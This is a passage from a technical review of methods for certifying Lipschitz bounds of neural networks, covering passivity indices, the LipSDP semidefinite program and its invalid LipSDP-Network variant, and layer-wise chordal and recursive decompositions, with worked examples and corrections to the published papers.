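With the right weights, the method recovers the product bound in this example. It can never give a tighter bound, at least for activations such as ReLU and tanh, whose slopes range up to 1. The matrix inequality for one layer must hold even if every neuron has slope 1, which gives Δy = WΔx, so the certified upper slope b_i of layer i is at least ‖W_i‖. The indices also fit a layer that multiplies every entry of its input by b_i. A chain of such layers multiplies its input by b_1 · b_2 · … · b_N, so any valid rule that uses only the indices must return at least this product, which is at least the product bound.

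If we also apply ReLU to the output of the network with weight matrices diag(2, 0.5) and diag(0.5, 2) and ReLU between them, each layer has the sector [0, 2], with δ = 0.5 and ν = 0. A layer that doubles its input and then applies ReLU has the same indices, so the best possible bound from the indices is 4. This equals the product bound, although the true constant is 1. The second number describes the angle between a layer's input and output, but not which input directions the layer stretches.

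Rahnama and colleagues suggest that a layer with a negative δ can be acceptable if other layers compensate for it. This cannot work for a Lipschitz bound. If δ is zero or negative, the layer's inequality permits arbitrarily steep slopes. The other layers' inequalities permit positive slopes, so together the inequalities allow the whole network to be arbitrarily steep.

The lower slope may still be useful for other purposes, such as proving that a system with a neural network controller is stable, which Aquino and colleagues mention. One can also replace the scalar indices with matrices. Ru, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Matrix-Valued Passivity Indices*, call scalar indices restrictive for systems with several inputs and outputs. Pauli and Wang (2024), in *LipKernel*, use more general layer-wise matrix inequalities to design networks with a prescribed Lipschitz bound.

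### The condition on spectral norms

Enforcing the matrix inequality during training would require solving a semidefinite program at every gradient step, or at least every few epochs. Aquino and colleagues therefore derive a simpler condition that guarantees it. Let σ be the smallest factor by which W stretches any vector. For δ > 0 and |p|σ² ≤ 1, the layer has indices δ and ν if

‖W‖ ≤ (1/|m|) · (1 − (δ + ½)(1 − |p|σ²) / (δ − ν)).

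For ReLU, this becomes

‖W‖ ≤ 2(−ν − ½) / (δ − ν).

The norm limit is positive only if ν < −½ and always stays below 2. With δ = 0.5 and ν = −1.5, the limit is 1 and the sector is [−1, 3], so the certified Lipschitz bound is 3. But we know without any certificate that a ReLU layer with spectral norm at most 1 has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. For a norm limit of 1, the sector is [−1, 1 + 1/δ], so choosing δ = 10 and ν = −11 instead reduces the bound to 1.1. The certified bound is always larger than the norm limit.

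Combining layers tightens the condition further. Two layers with δ = 0.5 and ν = −1.5 cannot be combined without weights, because the middle diagonal entry of A is −0.5 + 1.5 = 1, and a negative semidefinite matrix has no positive diagonal entries. If all ReLU layers share the same indices, A can be negative semidefinite only if −ν < δ. The norm limit is then below 1 for every layer, so any network that meets these limits already has a product bound below 1.

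In the abstract of their preprint, Aquino and colleagues call the spectral-norm condition "equivalent" to the matrix inequality, but in the journal version they call it "sufficient". The journal version is right. A ReLU layer whose weight matrix is the identity satisfies the matrix inequality for δ = 1 and ν = 0, but the norm condition rules out ν = 0 for every ReLU layer.

Leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small number a instead of setting them to zero, which makes p positive. Aquino and colleagues also argue that the condition favours leaky ReLU for this reason. Their argument fails for layers that reduce the width, because such a layer maps some nonzero vector to zero, so σ = 0 and p no longer affects the condition. For these layers, leaky ReLU with a = 0.1 raises m from 0.5 to 0.55 and makes the norm limit 9% lower than for ReLU.

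### What the earlier papers proved

The workshop paper considers a much weaker attacker, who can only add the same number to every entry of the input. It requires every layer to have a positive ν and encourages this in training by penalising layers whose weights add up to too little. But a positive ν only sets a minimum on a layer's response, so it doesn't limit how much the layer amplifies a perturbation. A layer that multiplies its input by 1,000 satisfies the inequality with ν = 1, and three such layers amplify a perturbation a billionfold. The paper's bound on the output change contains a constant that Rahnama and colleagues say can be chosen almost freely, and choosing a large enough value would make the bound arbitrarily small. In their tests on regression problems, with 2, 6 or 12 hidden layers, no measured output change exceeded the computed bound, but these tests don't supply the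 step missing from the proof.

The successor paper uses both indices and allows arbitrary perturbations of limited Euclidean length. Its training rule limits each layer's spectral norm to 1/δ² + 2|ν|/δ. The proof shows that a layer with indices δ and ν meets this limit, but not that a layer meeting the limit has these indices. For example, the MNIST experiments use δ = 0.90 and ν = 0.27 for some layers, which gives a limit of 1.83. The function y = −x meets this limit with norm 1, but its supply rate is −2.17x², so it does not have these indices. The MNIST network has 784 inputs followed by layers of 50, 20 and 10 neurons. Every layer reduces the width, so none of them can have the positive ν assigned to it.

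The combination step also has a gap. A can be negative semidefinite only if (ν_1 − ν)(δ_N − δ) ≥ ¼, a condition that follows from its corner entries. The paper's example fails this condition, because the two factors are 0.03 and 0.08 and their product is 0.0024.

If a network had positive indices δ and ν, the paper's formula would limit the output change to √(1/δ² + 2ν/δ) times the length of the perturbation. Rahnama and colleagues attacked their MNIST networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps in the direction that most increases the network's error. The table gives the mean output change for perturbations of length 0.1.

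| Network | Measured mean change | Bound as printed | Bound from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.89, ν = 0.28 | 0.244 | 0.435 | 0.138 |
| δ = 0.95, ν = 0.26 | 0.202 | 0.407 | 0.129 |
| δ = 1.1, ν = 0.22 | 0.170 | 0.352 | 0.111 |
| Ordinary training | 1.233 | – | – |

The printed bounds match the formula only if one takes the square root of the perturbation length as well. The correctly calculated bound is smaller than the mean output change in all three networks, so the networks do not have the indices the paper assigns them. The training did reduce the mean output change to a fifth or less of its value under ordinary training, but this is an empirical effect of limiting the norms.

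### Accuracy under attack

The same distinction applies to the accuracy figures. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, Rahnama and colleagues report an accuracy of at least 73% under a 100-step PGD attack of length 0.1, and at least 63% at 0.4. They compare this with 62% at length 0.1 in earlier work that combined spectral normalisation with adversarial training, although that work used fewer attack steps. On ImageNet, they trained the much larger ResNet50 and attacked it with the single-step fast gradient method. Their best network classified 61% of attacked images correctly at length 0.1 and 38% at 0.4, compared with 57% and 34% after ordinary training. A single-step attack is a weak test, and gains of four percentage points are little evidence of how the networks would fare against a stronger one.

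Aquino and colleagues trained a three-layer network on MNIST and an AlexNet with two convolutional and three fully connected layers on CIFAR-10, both with leaky ReLU. They compared their spectral-norm limits with ordinary training and with L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights. They attacked the networks with PGD and the fast gradient sign method, at strengths from 0.1 to 0.5. They plot the accuracies without tabulating them, and report that their networks did better than both baselines, especially under stronger attacks. They chose the indices for the whole network by trying several values on the MNIST model and keeping the best.

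The paper doesn't report certified radii or certified accuracy, and it is unclear which sector is meant to be certified. It gives the indices as ν = −2 and δ = 0.4 and the sector as roughly (−0.215, 0.465). By its own formula, these indices give a sector from −1.31 to 3.81, while the printed sector corresponds to ν = −0.4 and δ = 4. For a margin of 1.4 between the top two scores, the certified radius would be 2.13 with an upper slope of 0.465, but 0.26 with an upper slope of 3.81.

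The larger slope is the more plausible reading. Combining the layers requires ν_1 ≥ ν, so a network with ν = −0.4 needs ν_1 ≥ −0.4. If the first layer has fewer neurons than inputs, it can meet the spectral-norm condition only with ν_1 below −0.5.

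## One semidefinite program for the whole network

Passivity indices reduce each layer to two numbers before combining it with the others, which discards information about the directions in which the layer stretches. LipSDP, a method by Fazlyab and colleagues, avoids this reduction by putting the slope inequality of every neuron and all the weight matrices into a single semidefinite program, whose solution is a Lipschitz bound for the whole network. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), LipSDP gives the tightest bounds of any method that runs in polynomial time.

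### Building the matrix inequality

Assume that the activation function has slopes between 0 and 1. Neuron j of layer i then satisfies Δz_ij(Δv_ij − Δz_ij) ≥ 0 for every pair of inputs. Multiply this inequality by 2λ_ij, where λ_ij ≥ 0 is the neuron's multiplier, and add up the results for all neurons in the layer. Let Λ_i be the diagonal matrix of the layer's multipliers. Since Δv_i = W_iΔz_{i−1}, the sum is

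2Δz_iᵀΛ_i(W_iΔz_{i−1} − Δz_i) ≥ 0.

The output difference is W_NΔz_{N−1}, so √ρ is a Lipschitz bound if ρ|Δz_0|² − |W_NΔz_{N−1}|² ≥ 0 for every pair of inputs. As in the example with a single neuron, we subtract the weighted slope inequalities from this target and ask that the result still be nonnegative:

ρ|Δz_0|² − |W_NΔz_{N−1}|² − Σ_i 2Δz_iᵀΛ_i(W_iΔz_{i−1} − Δz_i) ≥ 0 for all vectors Δz_0, …, Δz_{N−1}.

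The sum runs over the hidden layers, i = 1 to N − 1. The left side is a quadratic function of the stacked differences, so the condition means that one symmetric matrix is positive semidefinite. For a network with three weight matrices, its block rows are

- (ρI, −W_1ᵀΛ_1, 0)
- (−Λ_1W_1, 2Λ_1, −W_2ᵀΛ_2)
- (0, −Λ_2W_2, 2Λ_2 − W_3ᵀW_3).

Each additional layer adds one block row and one block column. Each slope inequality involves only two neighbouring layers, so the matrix is block tridiagonal, with nonzero blocks only on the diagonal and directly beside it. Later methods use this pattern to split the matrix into smaller ones. For slopes between α and β, the blocks beside the diagonal are multiplied by α + β, and the diagonal block before layer i gains the term 2αβW_iᵀΛ_iW_i.

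As in the single-neuron example, a solution proves the bound because every subtracted term, and therefore the target, is nonnegative for the differences that the network produces. A bound can be true even when no solution exists, because the matrix inequality must also hold for combinations of differences that no pair of inputs produces.

Finding the best bound is a semidefinite program, and therefore convex, because the weights are known and the unknowns, ρ and the multipliers, enter the matrix linearly.

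### Why the result never exceeds the product bound

One valid choice of multipliers reproduces the product bound. Give all neurons in layer i the same multiplier λ_i. The layer then contributes

λ_i|Δz_i − W_iΔz_{i−1}|² + λ_i|Δz_i|² − λ_i|W_iΔz_{i−1}|²

to the left side of the condition. Now work backwards from the output. Set λ_{N−1} = ‖W_N‖², then λ_{i−1} = λ_i‖W_i‖² for each earlier layer, and finally ρ = λ_1‖W_1‖². With these values, each negative term is at most as large as the positive term from the layer before it, so the whole expression is nonnegative. The bound √ρ is the product of all the spectral norms.

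This choice fixes the multipliers one layer at a time, using only one number from each weight matrix. LipSDP optimizes them jointly and can also use the directions in the matrices. Its candidates include the product-bound multipliers, so its optimal bound is never worse than the product bound.

The same argument shows that the matrix inequality always has a solution. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) gives a short proof for one hidden layer, but it uses the multiplier ½‖W_2‖², which is too small. The proof works with any larger multiplier. For the network 3 · ReLU(2x), the multiplier ½‖W_2‖² produces the matrix with rows (ρ, −9) and (−9, 0), which is not positive semidefinite for any ρ.

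### One multiplier per neuron or one per layer

Fazlyab and colleagues offer two versions of the program. LipSDP-Neuron gives every neuron its own multiplier, while LipSDP-Layer uses one for each hidden layer. For a network with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 100, 50 and 20 neurons, LipSDP-Neuron has 171 unknowns and LipSDP-Layer has 4. The matrix has 954 rows in both cases.

The diagonal example, with W_1 = diag(2, 0.5) and W_2 = diag(0.5, 2), shows what the extra multipliers achieve. All the blocks are diagonal, so the matrix inequality separates into one condition per neuron. For a neuron with incoming weight a and outgoing weight b, the condition is

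ρ ≥ a²λ² / (2λ − b²), with λ > b²/2.

The right side is smallest at λ = b², where it equals a²b². LipSDP-Neuron can therefore use λ = 1/4 for the first neuron and λ = 4 for the second. Both conditions become ρ ≥ 1, so the bound is 1, which is exact.

LipSDP-Layer must use the same λ for both neurons. The best shared value, λ = 17/8, gives a bound of 17/8 = 2.125. This is lower than the Combettes–Pesquet bound of 2.5 and the product bound of 4, but more than twice the true constant.

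The bound is loose because a shared multiplier uses only the sum of the slope inequalities. Suppose the input difference is (4, 1), so the differences entering the two neurons are 8 and 0.5. The sum permits an output difference of 4.25 at both neurons, because the first neuron's term is 4.25 · (8 − 4.25) = 15.94 and the second's is 4.25 · (0.5 − 4.25) = −15.94, which cancel. The second neuron would need a slope of 8.5 to produce that difference. The network's output difference would be (2.125, 8.5), exactly 2.125 times as long as the input difference.

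Having one multiplier per neuron also makes the certified bound independent of how the weights are scaled. If we halve the weights going into a ReLU neuron and double those coming out, multiplying its λ by 4 leaves the bound unchanged. LipSDP-Layer cannot adjust λ for a single neuron. When we rescale the diagonal example so that both weight matrices become the identity, the LipSDP-Layer bound drops from 2.125 to 1, although the network still computes the same function.

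For networks with one hidden layer, LipSDP-Layer is never worse than the Combettes–Pesquet bound. The summed slope inequality is equivalent to |2Δz − Δv| ≤ |Δv|, the property of the activation function that Combettes and Pesquet use. The S-lemma guarantees that using a multiplier does not loosen the bound when there is only one quadratic inequality. LipSDP-Layer therefore computes the largest amplification that this inequality allows, whereas the Combettes–Pesquet formula adds separate upper bounds on two parts of the output.

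### The invalid third version

The original paper by Fazlyab and colleagues contained a third version, LipSDP-Network, which they presented as the most accurate. It added an inequality for every pair of neurons, based on the fact that all neurons use the same activation function. For slopes between 0 and 1, the inequality for neurons i and j was

(Δz_i − Δz_j)((Δv_i − Δv_j) − (Δz_i − Δz_j)) ≥ 0,

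with its own nonnegative multiplier. These pairs raised the number of unknowns from about n to about n²/2 for a network with n hidden neurons. Fazlyab and colleagues reported that the resulting bounds almost coincided with the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they took to be a lower limit on the true constant.

Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, showed that the pair inequality is false. In their counterexample, the value entering one ReLU neuron rises from −1.5 to 0 between two inputs of the network, and the value entering a second rises from 0 to 1. Then Δv = (1.5, 1), but Δz = (0, 1), because the first neuron outputs 0 at both inputs. The left side of the inequality is (−1) · (0.5 + 1) = −1.5. Pauli and colleagues print −2 for twice this quantity, which should be −3, but the inequality fails either way because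 both values are negative.

They also gave a complete network for which the program certifies a false bound. It has one input, two hidden neurons with tanh activation, and one output:

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5.

This function closely approximates the cosine between −π/2 and π/2, and its steepest slope is about 0.93. Both hidden neurons have the same incoming weight, −1, so Δv_1 = Δv_2 for every pair of inputs. The pair inequality then reduces to −(Δz_1 − Δz_2)² ≥ 0, which forces Δz_1 = Δz_2. Under this constraint, the output difference, Δz_2 − Δz_1, is always zero, so the program certifies any positive number as a Lipschitz bound.

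The original proof goes wrong when it moves from one input to two. For a single input, the pair inequality holds because v_1 and v_2 enter the same function φ, so φ(v_1) − φ(v_2) and v_1 − v_2 obey the slope restriction. To extend this to differences between two inputs, Fazlyab and colleagues define a shifted function φ(v + δ) − φ(v) for each neuron and apply the single-input result to these functions. But that result requires the same function at every neuron, and the shifted functions differ whenever the neurons start from different values v. In the ReLU example, the first neuron's shifted function is flat up to δ = 1.5, while the second neuron's rises from δ = 0.

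We cannot tell from differences alone whether two neurons share an activation function. A ReLU neuron can have any average slope between 0 and 1 over a given input difference, depending on the starting input. Any valid inequality for Δv and Δz must therefore hold for every combination of slopes, just as it would if each neuron had its own activation function.

Fazlyab and colleagues removed LipSDP-Network from the amended version of their paper. The proofs for LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer don't use the pair inequality, so their bounds remain valid. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses only diagonal multiplier matrices to avoid the counterexample.

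The error also affected *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* by Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022). Their method, Chordal-LipSDP, splits the large matrix inequality into smaller ones. A parameter τ allows couplings between neurons at most τ places apart in the network's numbering, and they presented larger values of τ as a way to get tighter bounds with little extra computation. In a footnote added after publication, they acknowledge that, in general, only τ = 0 certifies the Lipschitz constant, a setting that has no couplings and is identical to LipSDP-Neuron. The experiments used τ from 0 to 6, so the smaller estimates obtained with τ ≥ 1 are not certificates. The splitting technique is still valid.

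The program can couple neurons correctly if it contains the values entering them as well as the differences. An appendix to the amended paper by Fazlyab and colleagues does this by fixing one of the two inputs. The matrix inequality then includes the biases and about n²/2 additional multipliers, and the resulting bound applies only to changes from that input. Fazlyab and colleagues left the question of how much the couplings improve the bound to future work.

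*Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (2025) studies the same single-input couplings in DeepSDP, a related program that checks a network's outputs over a set of inputs without computing a Lipschitz bound. It proves that DeepSDP is exact under certain conditions even without the couplings, so adding them cannot improve the result in those cases.

### The original experiments

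Fazlyab and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers to more than 97% accuracy on MNIST and found that LipSDP-Neuron gave smaller bounds for them than CPLip (the Combettes–Pesquet method) or SeqLip. On a network trained on Iris, a small dataset with three classes of flowers, they report that the product bound and CPLip were considerably looser than LipSDP. They show these results only in plots, so the size of the improvement is hard to state precisely.

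They also conclude that the LipSDP bounds on the MNIST networks are close to the true Lipschitz constants, because the bounds are close to the norm of the product of all the weight matrices. But that norm can exceed a ReLU network's true constant, so the comparison shows only that the bounds leave little room for improvement by a method that must cover every activation function with slopes between 0 and 1.

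The table gives run times in seconds for networks with one hidden layer, measured in MATLAB with the commercial solver MOSEK on a nine-core processor with 16 GB of memory.

| Hidden neurons | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Layer |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 27.9 | 17.9 |
| 2,000 | 200.9 | 146.1 |
| 3,000 | 734.6 | 473.3 |

LipSDP-Neuron takes about 140 times as long on a network with six times as many neurons. At 3,000 neurons, LipSDP-Layer has only two unknowns instead of 3,001, but it takes just over a third less time. Its matrix still has more than 3,000 rows, and the size of that matrix largely determines the running time.

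Deep networks with 100 neurons per layer were divided into groups of five layers, and the groups' bounds were multiplied. For a network with 500 hidden layers, or 50,000 hidden neurons, LipSDP-Neuron took about 12 minutes and LipSDP-Layer about 4. Those times cover roughly a hundred separate bounds, each for only five layers, so no single program came near to containing 50,000 neurons.

A further experiment used LipSDP to compare training methods. Networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations had lower Lipschitz bounds than ordinarily trained networks. Strengthening the robust training of a network with 50 hidden neurons lowered both its accuracy and its Lipschitz bound. Networks with leaky ReLU had larger bounds than networks of the same architecture with ReLU, at the same 97% accuracy. These results compare upper bounds, so they don't show how much the true Lipschitz constants differ.

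### What remains conservative

LipSDP treats neurons as independent, so it cannot exclude combinations of active neurons that never occur. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has Lipschitz constant 1, but LipSDP-Neuron gives 2, the same as the product bound. The matrix inequality doesn't contain the biases, so LipSDP's bound must be valid for every network with the same weight matrices. Adding a bias of 1 to each hidden neuron gives ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(1 − x), which has slope 2 between x = −1 and x = 1 because both neurons are active there, so the bound cannot be below 2.

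In *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022) use the term "formal global Lipschitz constant" for the largest Lipschitz constant a network could have if every pattern of active neurons were possible. For the Euclidean norm, this is the sharper quantity that Combettes and Pesquet computed by trying every on-off pattern, and the LipSDP bound is never smaller than it.

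LipSDP's bound can also exceed the formal constant, because the method requires a single weighted sum of the slope inequalities to prove the target. Control theorists call this step the S-procedure. With several inequalities, the target can be true even when no such sum proves it, which is why *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) calls the step lossy.

Wang and colleagues bound this loss for networks with one hidden layer and one output. They write the formal constant as a maximisation problem, relax it to a semidefinite program, and show that LipSDP-Neuron is the dual of that program, so both have the same optimal value. A known result about such relaxations implies that the LipSDP-Neuron bound is at most √(π/2), or about 1.25, times the formal constant. Guaranteeing a smaller factor is NP-hard. They note that this is also a reason to doubt the claim that LipSDP-Network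 is more accurate and still runs in polynomial time.

The slope interval also loosens the bound, because it must cover the whole input space. A ReLU neuron may stay on for every input near a particular image, but the global program still allows it any slope between 0 and 1. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) gives each neuron its own slope interval, so bounds can be computed for a limited region of inputs.

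Even for a global bound, an unnecessarily wide slope interval makes the result much looser in a deep network. Pauli and colleagues use the sigmoid's correct upper slope of 1/4 instead of 1, which divides the certified bound by 4 for every hidden layer. With five hidden layers, the bound becomes 1,024 times smaller.

### Bounds for the maximum norm

LipSDP measures perturbations by their Euclidean length, but many attacks limit the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel. If no pixel of a 784-pixel image changes by more than ε, the Euclidean length of the perturbation is at most √784 · ε = 28ε. A Euclidean Lipschitz bound L therefore gives a bound of 28L for the maximum norm. This bound is usually loose, because the worst perturbation in the Euclidean norm rarely changes every pixel equally.

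Wang and colleagues compute a bound for the maximum norm directly, for networks with a single output such as one class score. An equivalent form of their program replaces the term ρ|Δx|² in LipSDP with

τ_1Δx_1² + τ_2Δx_2² + … ,

where each input has its own unknown τ_k ≥ 0. If no input changes by more than ε, this sum is at most (τ_1 + τ_2 + …)ε². The program minimises the sum of the τ_k, and its square root is the Lipschitz bound. The slope inequalities for the hidden neurons stay the same. Because each neuron contributes its own inequality, Wang and colleagues point out that the construction also extends to networks with connections that skip layers.

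They tested the program on MNIST networks with more than 92% accuracy and compared it with LiPopt, an earlier method based on polynomial optimisation. The table gives their results for the score of one class. The steepest slope comes from 200,000 random inputs, so it is a lower bound on the true constant.

| Network | Semidefinite program | LiPopt | Product of matrix norms | Steepest slope found |
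|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 16 hidden neurons | 185 | 259 | 579 | 175 |
| 2 layers, 256 hidden neurons | 425 | 1,012 | 2,697 | 307 |
| 8 layers, 64 neurons per hidden layer | 8,327 | – | 82,370,000 | 1,131 |

For the smallest network, they could also try every activation pattern. The resulting formal constant was 175.24, the same as the steepest slope they found, so this must be the true constant to the precision reported. The semidefinite program overestimates it by 6%. For the network with 256 hidden neurons, the program overestimates the true constant by at most 38%.

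On the eight-layer network, the bound is almost 10,000 times smaller than the product of the matrix norms, but it may still be up to seven times too large. Computing it took 330 seconds per class. LiPopt could not handle this network and was slower on the smaller ones. On the network with 16 hidden neurons, it took 1,572 seconds, compared with 28 for the program described here.

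## Splitting the large program into layers without loss

The product bound and the passivity indices certify one layer at a time and give looser bounds than LipSDP, which puts all layers into one matrix. They are looser because neighbouring layers share only one or two numbers. The large matrix inequality is equivalent to a chain of small ones, one per layer, if neighbouring layers share a full matrix instead. This interface matrix defines a weighted length for the difference between two hidden states, in which some directions count more than others.

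### From the input forwards

Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, derive such a chain by eliminating one layer at a time, a technique they take from work on controllers for chains of connected systems. They divide LipSDP's condition by ρ, write F for 1/ρ, and absorb the factor 2/ρ into the multipliers. For slopes between 0 and 1, the condition becomes

|Δz_0|² − F|W_NΔz_{N−1}|² − Σ_i Δz_iᵀΛ_i(W_iΔz_{i−1} − Δz_i) ≥ 0 for all vectors Δz_0, …, Δz_{N−1},

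and the Lipschitz bound is 1/√F. The interface matrices follow from the recursion

M_0 = I

M_i = Λ_i − ¼ Λ_i W_i M_{i−1}⁻¹ W_iᵀ Λ_i for i = 1, …, N − 1.

Their theorem states that LipSDP's matrix is positive definite exactly when M_1, …, M_{N−2} and M_{N−1} − F W_NᵀW_N are all positive definite. LipSDP requires only a positive semidefinite matrix, but requiring a positive definite one gives the same best bound, because solutions that satisfy the stricter condition come arbitrarily close to it.

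One step of the proof consists of completing a square. Let e = Δz_{i−1} − ½M_{i−1}⁻¹W_iᵀΛ_iΔz_i. Then

Δz_{i−1}ᵀM_{i−1}Δz_{i−1} − Δz_iᵀΛ_i(W_iΔz_{i−1} − Δz_i) = eᵀM_{i−1}e + Δz_iᵀM_iΔz_i,

as expanding the right side confirms. On the right, Δz_{i−1} appears only in e. The matrix inequality has to hold for every Δz_{i−1}, including the one that makes e zero, so the first term cannot compensate for a negative value elsewhere. It cannot do any harm either, because M_{i−1} is positive definite. What remains is a condition of the same form with one layer fewer, starting from M_i instead of M_{i−1}. Repeating the step up to the last hidden layer gives the theorem in both directions.

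The same identity shows that the chain is a dissipativity argument. For differences that the network really produces, the slope term Δz_iᵀΛ_i(W_iΔz_{i−1} − Δz_i) is nonnegative, and so is eᵀM_{i−1}e. Therefore

Δz_iᵀM_iΔz_i ≤ Δz_{i−1}ᵀM_{i−1}Δz_{i−1} ≤ … ≤ |Δz_0|².

The storage function ΔzᵀM_iΔz starts as the squared length of the input difference and never increases. The condition on the last layer then gives F|Δy|² ≤ |Δz_0|².

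In the diagonal example, W_1 = diag(2, 0.5) and W_2 = diag(0.5, 2). For a neuron with incoming weight a, the recursion gives the entry λ − ¼a²λ². Its maximum is 1/a², reached at λ = 2/a², so Λ_1 = diag(½, 8) and M_1 = diag(¼, 4). If the input difference has length at most 1, the hidden difference lies in an ellipse that reaches 2 in the first direction and ½ in the second. W_2 maps this ellipse onto the unit disc, so F can be as large as 1 and the certified bound is 1, which is the true constant.

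### From the output backwards

Pauli and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on general architectures, build the chain from the other end. They use dynamic programming, which solves a problem with several stages by starting at the last one and passing a function back to the stage before. Here the function V_k takes two possible hidden states after layer k and returns the squared distance between the outputs that the remaining layers compute from them. At the output, V_N(y, y′) = |y − y′|². If ℓ_k denotes the map that layer k computes, the earlier functions are

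V_{k−1}(u, u′) = V_k(ℓ_k(u), ℓ_k(u′)).

The square of the exact Lipschitz constant is the smallest ρ for which V_0(x, x′) ≤ ρ|x − x′|² for every pair of inputs.

Nobody can compute these functions for a large network, since each one depends on all pairs of hidden states. Pauli and colleagues therefore allow V_k to be any upper bound on the exact function, which doesn't loosen the final bound. They then restrict V_k to the quadratic form ΔzᵀX_kΔz, which does. For a single ReLU neuron, the exact function is zero whenever both inputs are negative, but a quadratic function of the difference has the same value for negative and positive inputs that differ by the same amount. This is why the method, like LipSDP, still certifies a Lipschitz bound of 2 for the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), whose true constant is 1.

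With quadratic functions, the condition for a fully connected layer followed by its activation function is that the matrix with block rows

(X_{k−1}, −W_kᵀΛ_k) and (−Λ_kW_k, 2Λ_k − X_k)

is positive semidefinite. The chain starts with X_0 = ρI, and the linear output layer requires X_{N−1} ⪰ W_NᵀW_N. Multiplying the matrix from both sides by the stacked vector (Δz_{k−1}, Δz_k) gives the decrease in storage across the layer minus twice the weighted slope term. Since that slope term is nonnegative for a real pair of inputs, the storage never increases.

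For fixed multipliers and ρ, the matrix ρM_i is the largest X_i that the layers before the interface allow, and the backward recursion gives the smallest X_i that the layers after it allow. A certificate exists exactly when the smallest does not exceed the largest, and any matrix between them is a valid X_i. M_i describes an ellipsoid containing every hidden difference that an input difference of length 1 can cause. The backward matrix describes the ellipsoid of hidden differences for which the remaining layers provably keep the output difference below √ρ. The bound holds if the first ellipsoid lies inside the second. In the diagonal example with ρ = 1, both matrices are diag(¼, 4), so the bound cannot be lowered.

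### Chordal decomposition

A third way to derive the same inequalities uses the pattern of zeros in LipSDP's matrix. This pattern defines a graph with one vertex for each row, where two vertices are joined if the matrix's block structure allows a nonzero entry in the row of one and the column of the other. Each neuron is joined to every other neuron in its own layer and to every neuron in the neighbouring layers. The maximal cliques, which are groups of mutually joined vertices that cannot be enlarged, are the pairs of neighbouring layers. The graph is also chordal, meaning that every cycle of four or more vertices has an edge joining two vertices that are not neighbours on the cycle.

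By a standard theorem, a matrix with a chordal pattern is positive semidefinite if and only if it is a sum of positive semidefinite matrices that are each zero outside one clique. Newton and Papachristodoulou (2021), in *Exploiting Sparsity for Neural Network Verification*, found a chordal pattern in a related program that verifies a network's outputs and used it to shrink the matrices without losing accuracy. *Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization* (2021) draws the network as a chain with one vertex per layer and one clique per link. Xue and colleagues applied the theorem to LipSDP and proved that the decomposed program has the same optimal value.

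The interface matrices appear where the cliques overlap. For a network with three weight matrices, hidden layer 1 belongs to two cliques, so its diagonal block 2Λ_1 has to be divided between them. Calling one share X_1 leaves 2Λ_1 − X_1 for the other, and the two smaller matrices have block rows

- (ρI, −W_1ᵀΛ_1) and (−Λ_1W_1, 2Λ_1 − X_1)
- (X_1, −W_2ᵀΛ_2) and (−Λ_2W_2, 2Λ_2 − W_3ᵀW_3).

These are the layer conditions of Pauli and colleagues with X_0 = ρI and X_2 = W_3ᵀW_3.

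For the network with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 100, 50 and 20 neurons, the decomposition replaces one matrix of 954 rows with three of 884, 150 and 70 rows, but it adds the entries of X_1 and X_2 as unknowns, which raises the number of unknowns from 171 to 6,496. Xue and colleagues instead treat each small matrix as unknown and require the small matrices to sum to the original one. *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* (2024) warns that these additional equations can cancel the benefit of the smaller matrices.

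The small inequalities still form one optimisation problem. X_1 appears in the inequalities for layers 1 and 2, and a larger X_1 makes the first harder to satisfy and the second easier. The solver has to choose all interfaces and multipliers together to reach LipSDP's bound. Xu and Sivaranjani's algorithms fix them one after another, which is much faster but can give a looser bound.

### How much information the interface needs

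If every interface matrix is a multiple of the identity, X_k = x_kI, the chain returns the product bound. The layer condition has to hold when every neuron has slope 1, so that Δz_k = W_kΔz_{k−1}. The slope term is then zero, and what remains is

x_{k−1}|Δz_{k−1}|² ≥ x_k|W_kΔz_{k−1}|².

This requires x_{k−1} ≥ x_k‖W_k‖², and over all layers ρ must be at least the square of the product bound. Giving each neuron its own multiplier doesn't help. In the diagonal example, the output layer requires x_1 ≥ 4, and the first layer then requires ρ ≥ 16. The resulting bound is 4, compared with 1 for a free matrix.

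A diagonal interface matrix is enough in that example only because the weight matrices are diagonal too. It is not enough for f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x| and has Lipschitz constant 1. The weight matrices are the column W_1 = (1, −1) and the row W_2 = (1, 1), so the output layer requires X_1 to be at least the 2 × 2 matrix of ones. If X_1 is free, it can equal that matrix, and the multipliers Λ_1 = I then prove ρ = 1. If X_1 has to be diagonal, the best choice is diag(2, 2), which gives ρ = 4 and a bound of 2, the same as the product bound. The off-diagonal entries matter because the output weights add the two hidden differences, and the opposite input weights prevent those differences from having the same sign.

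LipSDP-Layer restricts the multipliers but allows any interface matrix, and its bound is less loose in the diagonal example. With the best shared multiplier, 16/17 in the scaling of Xu and Sivaranjani, M_1 is about diag(0.055, 0.886) and the bound is 2.125. M_1 still reflects that the first layer stretches the first direction more, but it overestimates the stretch in both directions.

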